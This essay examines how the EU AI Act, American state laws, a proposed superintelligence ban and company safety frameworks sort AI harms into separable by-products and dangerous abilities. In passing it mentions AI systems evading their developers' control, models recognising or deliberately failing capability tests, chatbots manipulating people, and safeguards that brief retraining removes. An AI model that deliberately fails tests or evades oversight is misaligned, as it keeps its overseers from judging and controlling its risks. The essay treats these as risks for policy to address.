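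A government that treats an entangled risk as a by-product may wrongly believe it has removed the risk. For example, a regulator might require a model to score no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology, then let the developer publish its parameters. Anyone with the right data could then restore the missing knowledge with a little further training. Trading schemes could also give false assurance. A company can offset a tonne of carbon by removing a tonne elsewhere, but releasing a harmless model doesn't offset the risk from one that can help someone make a pathogen.

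The opposite error is to restrict AI when the harm could be removed separately, which gives up benefits unnecessarily. A cap on new data centres would lower emissions by limiting how much AI can run, although clean power could cut most of those emissions and leave every model running. A ban on unsupervised agents would prevent a good deal of useful work that they could do with much less risk on an isolated computer.

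Jones's stopping rule gives a rough estimate of the welfare lost from each error. Suppose AI carries an extinction risk of 2% a year and a developer announces that safety training has halved it. The government can believe this and allow 4.5 years of AI, or disbelieve it and allow none. The estimate assumes a risk aversion of 2 and measures expected welfare as the chance of survival times the utility of a year of life.

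| | The risk really is 1% | The risk is still 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Government allows 4.5 years of AI | Welfare rises by 1.4% | Welfare falls by 3.1% |
| Government allows none | No change | No change |

When a developer announces that it has separated an extinction risk from its product, wrongly believing it does about twice as much harm as wrongly doubting it, so the government should allow AI only if it is at least 70% confident that the announcement is true. With log utility and 40 years of AI, allowing it brings a 12% gain if the announcement is true and a 25% loss if it is false, which leads to almost the same threshold. The exact figure depends on made-up risks, but it suggests that developers should have to provide good evidence for such announcements.

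For smaller harms, it often makes more sense to try a remedy and measure the result than to wait for near certainty, because waiting prolongs the harm. If an employer edits race and sex out of a hiring model and the edit works badly, the employer can stop using it the following month.

People also notice the two errors at different times. A company that loses sales to a needless rule will complain immediately and may pay engineers to prove that the harm is separable. False assurance can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. But the loss from needless caution can also be hidden, because patients never learn which drugs a banned model would have led to. Governments can't rely on companies to sort harms for them, because a developer has reason to call its emissions unavoidable and its hacking risk solved, even though the evidence suggests that the emissions are much easier to remove.

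### Defences that leave the ability alone

Societies can also adapt to a dangerous ability without removing it or restricting who has it. Repairing software before anyone attacks it makes a hacking model less dangerous without making it less useful. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and a bank can phone a customer before releasing a large payment, in case a chatbot has talked the customer into it. These measures are especially valuable for entangled risks because they don't require separating the harmful ability from the useful ones. They also work against open-weight models.

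Ramakrishnan notes that a staged release, like that of Mythos Preview, can give defenders time to adapt. Suppose they get six months, and a repair takes three months to write. If hospitals update their equipment once a year, with the dates spread evenly over the year, only about a quarter of them will be safe by the end of the six months. If they update every month, all of them will be. Faster updates would therefore help these hospitals more than doubling the head start, which would still leave a quarter of them exposed.

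Liability rules also affect how much care defenders take. Shavell shows that if drivers had to pay for every injury, however carelessly the victim had behaved, pedestrians would have no financial reason to look before crossing. Similarly, a hospital that could always recover its losses from an AI developer would have less reason to install updates. Courts can restore the reason to take care by denying compensation to careless victims. But no liability rule can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

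Adaptation can't replace limits on the most dangerous systems, because nobody has a defense against a system that plans better than people and has begun to work against them. Adaptation also tends to cost those who had no part in creating the danger, such as a hospital that has to hire more engineers because AI has become better at hacking. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would apply equally to models that read medical scans and models that write exploits, and would slightly reduce the use of both, but the revenue could also pay for the hospital's security updates.

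## How do current laws and company rules sort AI harms?

Few AI laws explicitly distinguish by-products from dangerous abilities, but many treat the two differently. Lawmakers tend to regulate bias according to what a system is used for, and help with weapons or hacking according to how capable the model is. Scientific advisers have begun to make a similar distinction. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

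### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers a wide range of harms. AGORA's unofficial copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

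This definition ties the risk to a model's capability relative to other models. Suppose a model can break into hospital networks in 2026. By 2028 it may be far behind the best models, so its risks may no longer count as systemic, but a hospital that still runs its 2026 software will be just as exposed to it. The definition makes sense if defenders have used the two years to adapt.

The Act treats energy very differently, setting no limit on its use and leaving environmental improvements to voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models do have to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to regulators on request. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that developers who don't know the figure can base it on the computing they used. European power stations already pay for their carbon under a separate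 trading scheme, but a model trained in America may run on electricity that carries no such charge.

A record of energy use also leaves out most of what determines emissions. Two models with the same energy figure could differ sixfold in emissions if one used the average electricity mix at America's largest data centres and the other used a grid as clean as France's. The Act lists training energy among the signs that a model is highly capable, so the same number can be used to measure environmental damage and to estimate dangerous ability. Developers who release open-weight models without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence don't have to document energy use.

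The Act addresses bias by regulating uses it calls high-risk, such as hiring. Developers have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. The data have to be sufficiently representative, which addresses the main fault in the early face-analysis programs. Developers also have to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, so the makers of the hospital software would have had to consider whether medical costs were a good measure of illness.

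The Act comes closest to defining a separable harm in its risk management rules for these high-risk uses. The rules cover only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Developers must eliminate a risk through design where technically feasible, then control any remaining risk and judge whether it is acceptable. This approach suits the hospital software, where changing what it predicted removed most of the bias. It is less helpful when fairness measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS, because the Act doesn't specify which measure a developer should satisfy.

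Developers often need to know people's race or sex to find and correct a bias, but European law tightly restricts the use of some of this information, including race. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets more developers and users of AI process this restricted data where it is strictly necessary for correcting bias. It also delayed the rules on high-risk uses because technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, so Europe will enforce its rules on the most capable models well before its rules on biases that developers already know how to reduce.

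### The code of practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A reference article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists four systemic risks that signatories always have to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

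Signatories must also look for other risks and consider a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, its permissions). *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists hacking and evading human oversight among the capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the propensities.

Scores on the bias tests were only weakly related to general capability, which supports treating bias as a propensity. However, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, part of the Act's explanatory text, treats systemic risks as increasing with capabilities and reach, and includes bias among them. Reach may well increase the harm from bias, since a biased model does more damage if more employers use it, but capability alone has no such clear effect.

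The code also acknowledges that reducing a risk can damage the service. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this takes more effort than a less selective method. The filtering experiments ran into the same difficulty.

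### What the Commission can now do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

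Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can inspect a model by asking for its parameters, its source code and any level of access that the developer's employees have. It can appoint independent experts and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors did. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

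These powers suit a risk tied to general capability when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the Commission can have the company withdraw the model or limit its use before anyone finds a way to remove the ability. They are much weaker against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The Act also generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, although developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks that stem from development. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

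### Bans that leave the ability in place

The Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate facts does not break this rule, however persuasive it is. This line is sensible because developers can reduce deception with little loss to most users. The ban may miss unintended false claims, such as the errors GPT-4o made when experimenters told it to rely on facts.

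Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amending regulation allows developers to keep the underlying ability to generate images. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system intended for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Only cleaning the data could remove the model's ability to make such material, while the others restrict it.

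A restriction may be the best available option for adult images, because a picture can look the same whether or not the person in it consented. Developers of systems meant for intimate images have to provide a way to collect and prove consent, so consent is checked outside the model.

The ban's weak point is how it treats changes made to a model after release. Safeguards are expected to withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't involve "significant technical modification". If brief retraining counts as significant, a developer could comply while publishing a model's parameters with a safeguard that others can remove in an afternoon. If it doesn't count, few safeguards on open-weight image models are likely to be adequate. The regulation requires authorities to consider how a developer released the system when they decide what corrections are reasonable, but this doesn't settle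 whether brief retraining is significant.

A similar problem could arise with the rule on systemic risk. A developer whose model meets the test for high-impact capabilities may argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The developer might offer filtered training data as evidence. A regulator who accepted that evidence for an open-weight model would also have to ask how easily someone could add the missing knowledge.

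### Computing as a stand-in for danger

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, such thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

For hazardous knowledge, which tends to rise with general capability, computing is a reasonable first guess. It is a poor guide to risks that depend on later training. A common approximation shows why:

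training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that became so persuasive after extra training, has about 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations, one fourteenth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. When Jin and colleagues repeatedly asked models for dangerous help, DeepSeek-V3 complied most easily.

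A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026. The threshold would miss a new model with the same abilities that worried lawmakers in 2024, and it would also cover many larger models that are far less capable than the leading ones.

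The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities. The law allows this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using evidence such as test results, the number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

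The duties apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks, so they may not cover specialised ones. A protein model that can rank mutations in a virus may be exempt, however much computing its developer used. This omission matters because the filters that keep viral knowledge out of such models are easy to reverse.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the companies that build the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the New York dates and deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois audit rule.

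| Law | In force from | Main additions to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,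 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

This wording treats hacking as a problem of autonomy. The damage could count if an AI agent shut down a hospital network by itself, but probably wouldn't if a criminal directed each step, even though the model would have used the same skill. Criminal law would mainly handle the second case. The definition also leaves out information that is already public in much the same form. That exception is reasonable for simple facts but riskier for knowledge scattered across many technical papers.

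Political persuasion, energy use and ordinary bias fall outside the California definition, but other laws cover some of these harms. For instance, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employment discrimination through AI, and New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. These rules rightly apply to a small company's hiring program as well as to a leading model, because a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be biased.

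Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's law also covers models a company uses only internally, which narrows the gap left by the European exemption for testing. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a company can limit its exposure to these fines by promising less. The Illinois audits may help outsiders learn whether a company kept its promises, but an auditor can hardly check a promise to act "as appropriate".

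### A ban on the ability itself

The state laws let companies build more capable models as long as they manage the risks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

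The bill assumes that the danger comes from the ability itself and that no safeguard can be trusted to contain it. If that is right, a ban avoids the false sense of safety that comes from treating a restricted ability as if it had been removed. The ban also gives up any benefits a more capable system would have brought to medicine or science, and no supplier could offer those benefits without the dangerous ability.

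Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. Any list of warning traits is likely to have this problem, because abilities such as planning, programming and working without supervision improve gradually, and companies already sell products that have them. A law that named one of these abilities without setting a threshold would ban ordinary AI office assistants along with the systems lawmakers fear. Lawmakers could set measurable thresholds, but they would then need tests that models can't recognise or deliberately fail.

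In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would restrict an activity rather than a general ability, so a model could keep its programming skill and a company would lose only the right to use that skill to build better AI. Inspectors would still have to decide when helping an engineer fix a training program counts as building the next model.

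### What companies promise

Companies' safety frameworks consist mostly of conditional promises. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, the company will add specified safeguards, and if those fall short, it should stop. The safeguards are usually restricting access, monitoring for misuse and guarding against theft, so under these frameworks the company keeps the capability and contains it.

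Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

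Most companies concentrated on known categories such as weapons and hacking, and scored near zero on looking for unanticipated risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. It is worrying that the promises are weakest for planning and autonomy, which are among the hardest abilities to limit without losing the service. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

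Microsoft's framework uses general capability as an early warning. Microsoft first tests models on general reasoning, planning, tool use and other skills, then examines a model more closely if the results suggest it may have high-risk abilities. This is a sound way to choose which models to examine, because hazardous knowledge and hacking skill tend to rise with general ability, and general tests are cheap and safe to run. But these tests can't show whether a particular model is dangerous. A general score is a poor predictor of whether a model will misuse a forbidden tool, and a small model that someone has trained for a single harmful purpose may score only modestly.

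### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. Under that version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by investigating misuse and through its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying.

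Persuasion fits those criteria badly. It usually works gradually, people can change their minds again, and much of the effect can fade within months. But an election result stands even after the opinions that produced it fade, and a company that stops tracking an ability has less reason to test for a sudden jump in it before release.

Other institutions classify persuasion differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The European code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed that code, so it has agreed to assess for European regulators a risk that it removed from its own framework.
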